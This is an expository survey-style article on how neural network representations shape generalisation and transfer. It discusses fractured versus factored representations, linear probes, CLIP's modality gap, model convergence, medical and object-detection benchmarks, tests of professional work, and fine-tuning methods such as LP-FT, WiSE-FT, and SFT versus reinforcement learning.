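Two other networks could match the first network's output on every input until the rule changes. One might use separate weights for positive and negative numbers. After training on the new rule with positive x, it would be right at x = 1 but still output 1 at x = −1. The other might share some weights between positive and negative numbers haphazardly, so the same training would move its output at x = −1 to 0.6, which is wrong under both rules.

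### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that training towards a fixed goal, usually by gradient descent, tends to produce networks like the third, with representations that are both fractured and entangled. They call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured when the information behind one concept is split into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts, and entangled when things that should be independent affect each other. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent things separate.

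Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network draws each picture by turning the position of each pixel into a colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Researchers can also draw a picture for any neuron in the network by colouring each pixel according to how active the neuron is there.

Picbreeder's users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks that generated them. This search was open-ended, meaning it had no fixed target. One line of pictures eventually led to an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull's network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two images look identical.

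The neuron pictures differ between the two networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neuron pictures are irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the output. The team also ran weight sweeps, in which they gradually changed one weight at a time and redrew the skull at each step. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, the sweeps distorted the whole picture. The paper shows sweeps the team selected, but the team also published the full set.

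The trained network still looked disordered when the team plotted combinations of neurons and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. They ran these checks because a network could look disordered only because its features are spread over combinations of neurons. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple.

This shows that two networks with the same outputs can be organised very differently, and that gradient descent can reach the worse organisation, but not that large models are organised that way. The network trained by gradient descent saw every pixel of a single picture, so encoding symmetry gave it no advantage, whereas a large model learns from millions of faces. Picbreeder's users also kept choosing pictures that led to interesting variations, which may have favoured networks that do well in weight sweeps.

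For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent behaviour as evidence. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese. In spring 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Separate mechanisms for similar tasks would explain both failures, but a lack of pictures of ape hands would also explain the second. GPT-4 solved the animal sum, though the team notes that better training coverage could have hidden the fracture without repairing it. Behaviour alone can't settle the question if wrong answers count as evidence for the hypothesis and right answers don't count against it. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) similarly argues on theoretical grounds that two representations can match on all observed data and still differ when someone intervenes on them.

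### Follow-up tests in 2026

Lehman, who also worked on the skull paper, and Stanley tested whether a network's organisation affects what it forgets. They trained networks on positive x only, moving the slope of |x| from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times, and then measured the error on negative x. A hand-built network like the first one above stayed almost correct as long as the slope changed in small steps. Networks trained from scratch forgot much faster. They also repeatedly trained the two kinds of skull network to open and close the mouth, using only pixels from the mouth area. After 30 rounds, the rest of the evolved network's skull was intact, but the rest of the other network's skull had visibly decayed.

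The evolved networks are unusual in other ways, so a further experiment on the butterfly, which used ordinary networks, is more convincing. Penalizing these networks during training for treating the left and right sides differently reduced later forgetting by 47%. Encouraging symmetry between top and bottom, which the butterfly lacks, increased forgetting.

A well-organised representation helps only when the new data fits its structure. After training on a sawtooth wave, which lacks the original symmetry, the hand-built network forgot more than the ordinary networks did. Similarly, a driving model that encodes police signals in one place might adapt easily to a new uniform but have more trouble in a country where the signals mean something else.

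Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to produce tidier representations during training. They added a second network that learns to compress the main network's internal activity, and rewarded the main network for making that activity easy to compress. They trained a small language-model-style network on half of the 9,312 possible division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. With only a standard technique that keeps weights small, the median run needed 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. Adding the compressor reduced the median to 8,000 steps.

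This result ties internal regularity to generalisation more directly than the skull example does, but the unseen problems were of exactly the same kind as the training problems. Some of the gain may also come from any limit on complexity, since training was still about three times as fast with a random compressor that never learned.

Gradient descent can also produce orderly features, depending on the network's architecture. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved skull network's sparse wiring, reset most of its weights and retrained it with gradient descent. Many of its neuron pictures became symmetric. They also took a dense network and removed neurons that duplicated others, cutting it from 5,477 weights to 343, and again found more regular features. Other ways of pruning to the same size didn't have this effect,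 and networks that were too shallow or too deep did worse.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives evidence against a general tendency towards entanglement. The study trained transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs, on artificial sequences produced by several independent processes. Suppose there are three processes with three hidden states each. Tracking the probability of every joint state takes 26 numbers, because there are 27 joint states and their probabilities add up to 1. Tracking each process separately takes two numbers per process, or six in total. The study found that transformers tend to track the processes separately. However, text from the web may not have the clean structure of these sequences.

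Tasks can share representations within a model, but the sharing can be incomplete and does not ensure that the model generalises well. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) located the weights that a language model used for a fact in one task and disabled them. This harmed the model's use of the same fact in some other tasks but not all, so the model had stored the fact partly in separate places. Tasks that involve choosing between answers shared more than tasks that involve writing one. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trained a model on seven tasks about cities, and the tasks came to share representations. But when the researchers then fine-tuned the model on new material, it generalised worse if the fine-tuning included certain tasks. They suggest that fracture, or gradient descent failing to make the right updates, may be the cause.

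No published study seems to have tested the hypothesis directly on a leading model of late 2026.

### Reading an unseen pair by addition

One kind of good organisation has a precise definition. A representation is linearly factored if the embedding of an image is the sum of one vector for each of its properties:

embedding(shape, colour) = u(shape) + v(colour)

Suppose a network gives these embeddings, each with two numbers (a, b):

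| Image | Embedding | 2a − b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (3, 1) | 5 | 4 |
| Blue square | (4, 3) | 5 | 7 |
| Red circle | (1, 3) | −1 | 4 |

Changing red to blue adds (1, 2). If the representation is linearly factored, a blue circle must be at (1, 3) + (1, 2) = (2, 5), even if no blue circle was in the training data. In the last two columns, 2a − b depends only on shape and a + b only on color. For the blue circle, 2a − b is −1, as for the red circle, and a + b is 7, as for the other blue shape. A classifier that learned these two rules from the first three images would classify the fourth correctly.

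Uselis and colleagues proved that with exact linear factoring, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the rest. With ten gestures and ten kinds of clothing, 20 combinations would be enough. The combinations have to be connected through shared values so that the vectors for all the values can be compared. The proof also assumes that the vectors are as independent as possible, which fails when the embedding has too few dimensions for the number of values.

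When the same team trained networks from scratch, the sum of two vectors explained over 80% of the variation in the networks' embeddings only if the training data covered more than three-quarters of the combinations. A network that learns only from the task therefore develops this additive structure only when few combinations are left to predict. The theorem is more useful for pretrained models, which might already have the structure from other data.

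To find out, the team estimated the vectors in existing models from two combinations per value, then used those vectors to classify unseen combinations. In each dataset, the best model recognised at least one property with over 90% accuracy, but no model was perfect. CLIP did best on colour, while DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, did best on properties such as shape and orientation. Pretrained models therefore have some of this structure, and how much depends on the property. The test used simple images, no gestures, and models much older than the assistants of late 2026.

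### What a linear probe can prove

Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what a network encodes. They freeze the network, record its internal vectors for a set of labelled inputs and train a simple classifier on them. For a vector h, the probe computes

score = w · h + c

and answers yes if the score is above zero. Only w and c change during training. High accuracy on new examples shows that the information is present and easy to extract, at least for inputs like those in the test.

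A probe's success doesn't show that the network will handle new combinations. Suppose the blue circle in the example above is at (5, 4) instead of (2, 5). The rule 2a − b now gives 6, so the classifier labels it a square. But a probe trained on all four images can still separate circles from squares, because b − a/4 is 2.75 for both circles and at most 2 for the squares. The embedding still encodes the shape, but the rule that fits the other three images gets the blue circle wrong.

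Uselis and colleagues also found that when networks were trained on a quarter to three-quarters of the combinations, probes could read both properties almost perfectly, while the networks still got many unseen combinations wrong. Unlike the networks, the probes had learned from examples of every combination.

A successful probe also can't show that the network uses the information. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers recovered the state of the board from the model's internal vectors, which suggested that it had learned how the game works. A later analysis found that it tracked changes to the board through many narrow rules, such as one for a move on a particular square when two neighbouring squares were occupied. To test whether a network uses information, researchers have to change that information inside the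 network and see whether the output changes as expected.

A linear probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing, because the network may encode it in a form that no linear rule can read. A probe with enough inputs can also fit meaningless labels. With vectors of 1,000 numbers, it can usually fit any labels on 1,001 examples, even random ones. Researchers therefore need to test probes on examples not used in training and compare them with probes trained on shuffled labels.

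### Doodles on a separate path

Representations can also match at the end of a network after earlier layers have processed them differently. Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions when their CLIP models failed on doodles of classes that had no doodles in the training data. Half of the doodle captions named the style, which might have led the model to represent doodles separately from everything else, and the final embeddings of doodles did form a separate group.

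The team trained a new model with captions that never mentioned style. The final embeddings of doodles now overlapped with those of other images, but accuracy on doodles of the unseen classes was only 0.7%. The middle layers still represented doodles differently. The team also traced circuits, meaning the neurons that contributed most to each prediction and the connections between them. On a measure of circuit similarity, doodles scored 0.218 against other styles, while the other styles averaged 0.268.

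They concluded that generalisation requires shared processing in the middle layers as well as similar final embeddings. This fits the idea of fracture well, because if a model processes a dog doodle and a dog photograph with different neurons, what it learned from photographs may not help with the doodle. But the evidence is a correlation, and the difference between the scores is modest. Overlap between two groups of embeddings also doesn't mean that each doodle is near photographs of the same object. A stronger test would be to make a model share more of its processing between styles and check whether it recognises more doodles.

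### The gap between images and text

CLIP's image and caption embeddings stay in separate regions, even though its training is meant to bring matching pairs together. *Mind the Gap*, a 2022 paper by Weixin Liang, Yuhui Zhang and colleagues, traced this gap to the start of training. A network with random weights maps its inputs into a narrow cone, and the image and text networks start with different cones. Contrastive training then preserves the gap because its objective depends on how close a caption is to its own image relative to other images, not on their absolute distance.

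A simple model shows why CLIP can work anyway. Suppose the gap adds the same vector g to every image embedding v. Ignoring the rescaling of embeddings to a fixed length, the similarity to a caption t is

(v + g) · t = v · t + g · t

When CLIP searches for the image that best fits one caption, g · t is the same for every image and doesn't affect the ranking. But g · t can differ between captions, so it can favour some of them when CLIP chooses a caption for an image. The 2022 paper found that changing the size of the gap could change zero-shot accuracy, though closing it wasn't always best.

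The gap also makes raw similarity scores hard to interpret. A photograph of an officer can be closer to a photograph of a cake than to the caption "a police officer", even if CLIP distinguishes officers from cakes. Embeddings can still factor linearly despite the gap, because a constant vector added to every image embedding cancels when one is subtracted from another.

### Detail that doesn't reach the answer

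VLMs that answer in words can fail even when their image encoders have the necessary information. In the leg-counting tests, a probe on one small encoder could separate four-legged from five-legged animals. *Hidden in plain sight*, a 2025 paper by Stephanie Fu, Tyler Bonnen and colleagues, tested open VLMs on a wider range of visual tasks, such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera or matching a point on one object to the same part of another. The researchers then solved the same tasks directly from the vectors of the models' own image encoders.

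The direct method did much better, and on some tasks the VLMs were close to guessing. The team considered three explanations: later layers lost the visual information, the prompts were poorly worded, or the language model failed to use the information it received. The visual information was still readable in the later layers, and adjusting the prompts helped little. Fine-tuning the language model helped most. The team concluded that the language model was the main bottleneck and often relied on its priors.

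The direct readout has an advantage because researchers design it for one task, while a VLM has to work out the task from a question. But performance improved after fine-tuning the language model, which is good evidence that the encoder wasn't the main problem on these tasks. This doesn't show that encoders capture everything, since the tasks were ones that encoders handle well. The open models tested are also now old.

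Outsiders can't probe the internal vectors of commercial models, but they can use paired questions to rule out some explanations for a model's errors. In the illusion tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 gave opposite answers to the "same" and "different" questions in 92.3% of cases, as it should, but both answers were correct in only 61.2%. So it usually understood the questions, and most of its errors came from misjudging the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to both questions in 46.8% of cases, which suggests that it often failed to handle the wording, a fault that a visual probe would not have found.

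### Do representations converge as models grow?

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed a more optimistic account, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from images and another from text. If so, disorder in representations might result from small models or narrow training, and scale would remove much of it.

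They relied on measures of similarity between representations. One kind compares neighbours by finding the ten images closest to a given image in each of two models and counting how many appear in both lists. Others compare the overall geometry, or how all the inputs are arranged relative to each other.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found two sources of error in such comparisons. Wider networks can score higher by chance. Deeper networks also have more chances at a high score, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Going from 24 layers in each model to 48 raises the number of pairs from 576 to 2,304. The study estimated the effect of chance by shuffling one model's inputs so they no longer matched the other's, then recalculating the scores.

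After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement on which inputs are neighbours remained. The study reports this as a lack of evidence for global convergence, not as proof that it doesn't happen. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that agreement on which inputs are neighbours increases with model size, but agreement on how far apart they are does not.

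This weaker form of convergence doesn't guarantee the structure that helps with new combinations. Finding a blue circle's representation by addition depends on distances and directions. In two models, a blue circle's nearest neighbours could be a blue square and a red circle, while only one model places the blue circle where addition predicts. These measures also don't show how a network arrives at its representation, so two models could have the same neighbours and both use separate circuits for doodles.

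Models may also converge partly because they learn from similar data. Udandarao and colleagues found that web datasets tend to lack the same concepts, so models trained on them could share the same weaknesses. Researchers could measure convergence separately on common and rare inputs to find out whether scale improves the organisation of representations where it is most needed. If representations converged for ordinary street scenes but not for improvised police signals, the shared model of reality would be limited to what the models' shared training data covers.

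## Transfer to specialised tasks

Gaps in web data matter most in expert fields. The web may have plenty of text about a rare disease but few scans of it, because hospitals keep most scans private. A model can then describe the disease correctly but fail to recognise it in an image. GPT-5 is a good example because researchers have tested it on both written medical cases and scans.

### Medical cases in words and in images

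In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work together to diagnose a simulated patient. The agents start with only the patient's initial complaint and must ask questions and order tests to learn more. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%.

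Most of this accuracy came from the underlying language models. GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the hard cases, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. Microsoft's system added about four points and cut the estimated cost of tests from $8,400 to about $5,400 per case. It helped weaker models more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

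*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tests diagnosis from the images themselves, using 50 difficult cases from several kinds of scan. Board-certified radiologists scored 83% and trainees 45%. GPT-5 scored 30%, the highest of five leading models. With only 50 cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%, but even 44% is far below the radiologists' score. CRASH Lab, the research group behind the test, reported in November 2025 that the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%, above the trainees. These are all 2025 models, and those of late 2026 may do considerably better.

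GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the text-based test and 30% on the one with scans. The tests used different cases, so the gap isn't an exact measure of how much harder scans are for the model, but there is good reason to expect a large difference. A chest scan might consist of 300 slices of 512 × 512 pixels, or nearly 79 million values. A radiologist reduces this to something like "a 2 cm nodule with spiky edges in the left upper lobe". To write that, the radiologist has to find the nodule, distinguish it from blood vessels, measure it and describe it in standard terms. A model given the scan has to do this work before it can use what it has learned from text about such nodules, while a model given the sentence can use that knowledge immediately.

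In Microsoft's test, the radiologist's part was already done. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) explains that another AI agent retrieved the details from existing case records whenever the system asked for them. If a model can only diagnose a scan after describing it correctly, then roughly

accuracy on scans = share described correctly × accuracy on correct descriptions

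Suppose GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 79% of the scans it described correctly, the same rate as on Microsoft's hard cases. It would then score 30% on scans if it described 38% of them correctly, since 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30. A direct test would give a model each patient's case twice, once as scans and once as a radiologist's description without the diagnosis.

The human scores aren't comparable across the two tests either. The physicians in Microsoft's test were generalists working alone, though specialists or whole teams usually handle cases this hard. The radiologists were working in their own speciality. The choice of doctors therefore partly explains why the models beat the physicians but did worse than the radiologists.

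Training on the test cases could also explain some of Microsoft's result, because the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes its cases with the answers. The system did almost as well on the emergency cases, which are less likely to have been in its training data because they come from a hospital database with restricted access.

### Objects in unusual images

*Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of images, including X-rays, aerial photographs, factory defects and volleyball plays. It contains 100 datasets, with 164,149 images and 564 categories in total. The team chose the datasets from a public site and manually removed those with common categories. The model has to draw a box around every object of each category, a task called object detection.

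To score a box, researchers compare it with the one a person drew:

IoU = area where the boxes overlap / total area they cover

If two boxes are 100 pixels square and one sits 10 pixels to the right of the other, they overlap on 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, so the IoU is 0.82. The team used ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and this box counts as correct at seven of them. Average precision (AP) summarises how many of a model's boxes are correct as it finds more of the objects. AP runs from 0 to 100 but is not the percentage of objects found, and even a good detector often scores between 50 and 60.

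The table gives average precision by field. GroundingDINO is a detector that takes written category names and was trained on large image collections. LW-DETRm is a smaller detector that the team trained separately on each collection.

| Field | Gemini 2.5 Pro, names only | GroundingDINO, names only | GroundingDINO, fine-tuned on 10 examples per category | LW-DETRm, all training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
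| Aerial | 8.4 | 21.8 | 31.8 | 55.2 |
| Documents | 13.3 | 7.9 | 29.6 | 59.1 |
| Plants and animals | 22.4 | 28.2 | 40.8 | 57.0 |
| Industrial | 9.7 | 10.3 | 37.5 | 68.5 |
| Medical | 3.5 | 2.1 | 17.9 | 52.5 |
| Sports | 11.2 | 13.0 | 33.1 | 56.5 |
| Other | 17.1 | 18.1 | 32.6 | 59.9 |
| All | 13.3 | 15.7 | 33.3 | 59.4 |

The last column helps show whether low scores come from unfamiliar images or just from difficult ones, which OODBench left open. Industrial images are the easiest for a detector trained on enough examples, yet GroundingDINO scores only 10.3 on them from names alone, or 15% of the fully trained score. It reaches 49% for plants and animals and 4% for medical images. If difficulty alone explained the low scores, the fully trained detector should have struggled with the same fields.

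The vocabulary, as well as the images, may be unfamiliar to a model. Some medical categories are acronyms, such as DIP and MCP, which name finger joints. A model might be able to find the joints but not connect them to the acronyms. Gemini did better than GroundingDINO on documents and slightly better on medical images, perhaps because it has learned more technical vocabulary.

Gemini's scores also understate what it could recognise. Average precision depends on how well a model ranks its boxes by confidence, but Gemini and Qwen2.5-VL often gave no confidence scores, so the team set the confidence to 1.0 for every box. If five of a model's ten boxes are right, it scores higher when it ranks those five first than when it gives all ten the same confidence. The team also limited the length of Gemini's replies, which may have cut off its answers on crowded images.

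Adding example images to Gemini's prompt lowered its average score from 13.3 to 9.2. Written instructions lowered it to 6.1, although they raised Qwen2.5-VL's from 5.4 to 7.4. In contrast, fine-tuning GroundingDINO on ten examples per category more than doubled its score. Its broad pretraining still helped, since small YOLO detectors given the same examples reached only about 23.

Better methods can score much higher with ten examples. In a 2025 competition on 20 of the collections, the winning team scored 50.1, compared with 33.3 for fine-tuned GroundingDINO. On medical images, the team scored 42.8, while GroundingDINO had scored 0.4 from names alone and 23.3 after fine-tuning. The winners had pretrained their detector on five million web images and added automatically labelled examples, so their gain came from more data as well as better use of the ten examples.

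These results are from spring 2025, and newer versions of Gemini had already been improving on the benchmark. The collections are public, so later models may have trained on them. More recent evidence from industrial images is mixed. In the counting tests described earlier, GPT-5 was less accurate on unedited industrial pictures than on other unedited pictures. But editing the industrial pictures didn't lower its accuracy, so it probably hadn't learned strong expectations about them that could mislead it.

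### Professional work

Office work seems much closer to web data than scans do, since models have learned from many reports, charts and programs. But professional tasks also require a model to decide what matters and notice when something has gone wrong. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

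The October edition of the test had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got about as much context as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt and no human help. People then checked the work against a list of requirements:

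score = requirements met / all requirements

A score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is ready to automate. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that a manager would reject or send back the models' work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it. The requirements that models meet may also be the easier ones.

No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch AI maintains the test. It removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI drops every task that models can do, models will always fail the ones that remain. The number of dropped tasks would be a useful measure of progress alongside the average score.

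Only some of the errors look like trouble with unfamiliar inputs. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Token limits are very familiar to a language model, and GPT-6 Astra could see that the answers were missing, but it failed to consider that its own set-up might be the cause.

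Claude Fable 5.1's problem with graphic design is closer to a distribution shift. It received many examples of Epoch AI's style and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. Web data contain many cluttered charts, so the model may have followed its prior from training instead of the examples. Or it may have recognised the style but overestimated how much information a reader could take in. Asking it to copy both a famous newspaper's style and a newly invented one would help distinguish these explanations.

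In the November research tasks, models also reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. Reusing ideas could mean that models struggle to go beyond their training data. Preferring a first draft to something better is more likely a failure of judgement, which would cause trouble on familiar subjects too.

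Other tests of professional work rank the same models differently. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments, in OpenAI's own results, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113, but a few missing tasks are unlikely to explain why Astra leads on this test and trails by 17 points on Epoch AI's. The tests probably measure different skills. Epoch AI's tasks include design and open-ended research, where models do worst.

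Average scores can also hide unreliability. On a test with real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions. If every question were equally hard and each attempt independent, its accuracy on a single attempt would be 91%, because 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62. The 62.5% figure would matter more to a company that needs the right answer every time.

Performance on freelance work is rising quickly from a low base. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the share of projects on which the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1%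 in July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 had the best score. In the first round, the most common fault was work below professional quality, followed by incomplete work. It is hard to tell from either fault whether the project was unfamiliar.

Web text should help less with robot control, but a general model has recently made a large gain there too. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 beat most systems built to control robots, and that its skills improved even on tasks it had never explicitly trained on. This is good evidence of transfer between robot tasks, but weaker evidence of transfer from text to robots, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much related training the model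 had.

### How fine-tuning can do damage

When a general model does badly in a field, developers often fine-tune it on examples from that field, as Waymo did with its driving VLM. This usually raises accuracy on similar examples but can lower it on examples that differ from the fine-tuning data. Ananya Kumar and colleagues explained why in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022).

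Consider a network that looks for fractures in X-rays from two hospitals, A and B, whose machines show fractures differently. Let a be the strength of the signs that hospital A's machines show, and b the strength of those that hospital B's machines show. The network computes

score = v × (w_A × a + w_B × b)

and reports a fracture if the score is above 2. The part in brackets is a feature that the network learned in pretraining, with w_A and w_B both equal to 1, so it already responds equally well to fractures from either hospital. The output layer, v, is new and starts at 0.

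The developers have images only from hospital A. Every fracture in them has a = 1 and b = 0, and the target score is 4. If they fine-tune all the weights together, training goes as follows:

1. The scores are too low, so training raises v.
2. Once v is above 0, a higher w_A also raises the scores, so training raises w_A too.
3. Since b is 0 in every image, changing w_B would have no effect on the error, and w_B stays at 1.
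4. Training stops when v × w_A reaches 4.

With very small training steps, w_A² − v² stays at its starting value of 1, so the weights end at about v = 1.88 and w_A = 2.13. Fractures from hospital A then score 4, but fractures from hospital B, with a = 0 and b = 1, score only 1.88, and the network misses all of them. The network still has the feature it needs, but its output layer has come to depend on the increase in w_A, which doesn't raise the scores of hospital B's images.

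If the developers keep w_A and w_B fixed and train only v, all of the change has to come from v, which ends at 4. Fractures from both hospitals then score 4. Researchers call this method linear probing and also use it to read information out of a network.

Real networks have millions of weights and their features are rarely this good, but experiments on them gave the same result. Across ten pairs of ordinary and shifted datasets, including satellite photographs from regions absent from the training data, full fine-tuning was on average 2 percentage points more accurate than linear probing on ordinary images and 7 points less accurate on shifted ones. The theory predicts this when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. If the features are poor, changing them does little harm.

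### Protecting what the model already knew

The same analysis suggests fixing this by training the output layer first and then fine-tuning the whole model. In the X-ray example, v is already 4 when full fine-tuning starts, so no error remains to push w_A away from w_B. On real data, some error remains and the features still move, but less. In the ten experiments, this two-stage method improved average accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point on ordinary images and 10 points on shifted ones.

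Even with CLIP's representations held fixed, the classifier that Radford's team fitted to them lost accuracy on most of the shifted sets, so it must have relied on patterns that helped only with ImageNet's photographs. CLIP also had an advantage over a network with a new output layer, because training on captions had already given it a working classifier.

Mitchell Wortsman, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues proposed a different remedy for such models in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, a 2022 paper. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages each weight of the model before and after fine-tuning:

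final weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × fine-tuned weight

With α at 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.2 to 0.8 ends at 0.5. Models between the original and the fine-tuned one still work because fine-tuning starts from the original weights, which keeps the two models close enough. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces nonsense.

WiSE-FT was 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods on five shifted versions of ImageNet, and 1.6 points more accurate on ImageNet itself. It needs no extra computation when the model is in use because the result is a single network. Ideally, developers would choose α using shifted examples. They may not have any, but the team found that 0.5 was usually close to the best choice.

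Both remedies preserve what the model already does well, so they are less useful in some specialised fields. GroundingDINO scored 2.1 on medical images before fine-tuning, so averaging its original weights with the fine-tuned ones might lose some of the new skill and gain very little. Both remedies should be more useful for plants and animals, where the untuned model already scores about half as high as the fully trained one.

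A hospital that fine-tunes a model should test it on images from other hospitals. As with the breast-tissue slides described earlier, a test on the hospital's own images may not show which model to trust elsewhere.

### Worked answers, rewards and examples in the prompt

Developers who fine-tune a language model have to choose a training method as well as which weights to change. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from another source. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

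*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, a 2025 paper by Tianzhe Chu, Yuexiang Zhai and colleagues, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, training used compass directions such as "north", and the test used "left" and "right".

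| Accuracy under the new rule (%) | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, in words | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation, in words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning almost destroyed an ability the model already had. Reinforcement learning improved that ability slightly, but only after some supervised training had taught the model to answer in the right format.

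Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal offered an explanation in another 2025 paper, *RL's Razor*. They found that the more a model's answers on the new task change during training, the more of its other skills it forgets. Reinforcement learning tends to change the answers less because it starts from ones the model already gives.

Suppose that a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 1% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. If supervised fine-tuning uses only worked answers by method B, the model has to make its rarest answer its usual one. Reinforcement learning can simply remove the wrong answers, leaving method A at 97% and method B at 3%. Both models are now always right. On a standard measure of change, the KL divergence, the first has moved by log(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6 and the second by only log(1/0.31) ≈ 1.2. (The percentages are invented.)

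Reinforcement learning is a poor choice when a model almost never succeeds at a task. If a model reads a kind of scan correctly once in 10,000 attempts, it will make 10,000 attempts on average for each success that training can reward. Developers first have to give it worked examples or break the task into parts that it can sometimes do.

Later work has weakened the contrast between the two methods. In October 2025, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* revisited the card game and found that supervised fine-tuning had failed largely because every training prompt worded the rules the same way, so the model could ignore them. When the researchers varied the instructions, the model adapted to new ones much better, and adding written reasoning helped it with harder problems. With both changes, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning also transferred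 in the 2026 experiments by Cao's team, where training on worked logic puzzles improved results on plain-English tasks. The variety of the training data seems to matter at least as much as the method, as it did for coloured shapes and for sketches.

A user can also leave the weights alone and put the new information in the prompt. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning in a 2025 study, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using the same made-up facts for both methods so that the models couldn't already know them. Models generally generalised more flexibly from facts in the prompt than from fine-tuning. For example, a model told in the prompt that one invented animal was more dangerous than another could infer that the second was less dangerous than the first, which fine-tuned models often failed to do. The team then had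 a model write out such inferences and added them to the fine-tuning data, which made fine-tuning generalise better.

Examples in the prompt lowered Gemini's scores on Roboflow100-VL, which seems to contradict this, but the tasks have different requirements. To use a made-up fact about animals, the model only has to combine words and relations that it already represents well. An example of a rare defect helps only if the model's representation separates that defect from ordinary scratches. If it doesn't, fine-tuning can change the representation, but more examples in the prompt can't. The prompt's format also matters. Robicheaux and colleagues suspect that developers trained these models to detect objects from rigid prompts, which would make extra material a distraction.

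The results in obscure programming languages fit the same explanation. Solved examples in the prompt hardly helped, because a few short programs can't make up for how much less training models have had in these languages than in Python.

### What each field still lacks

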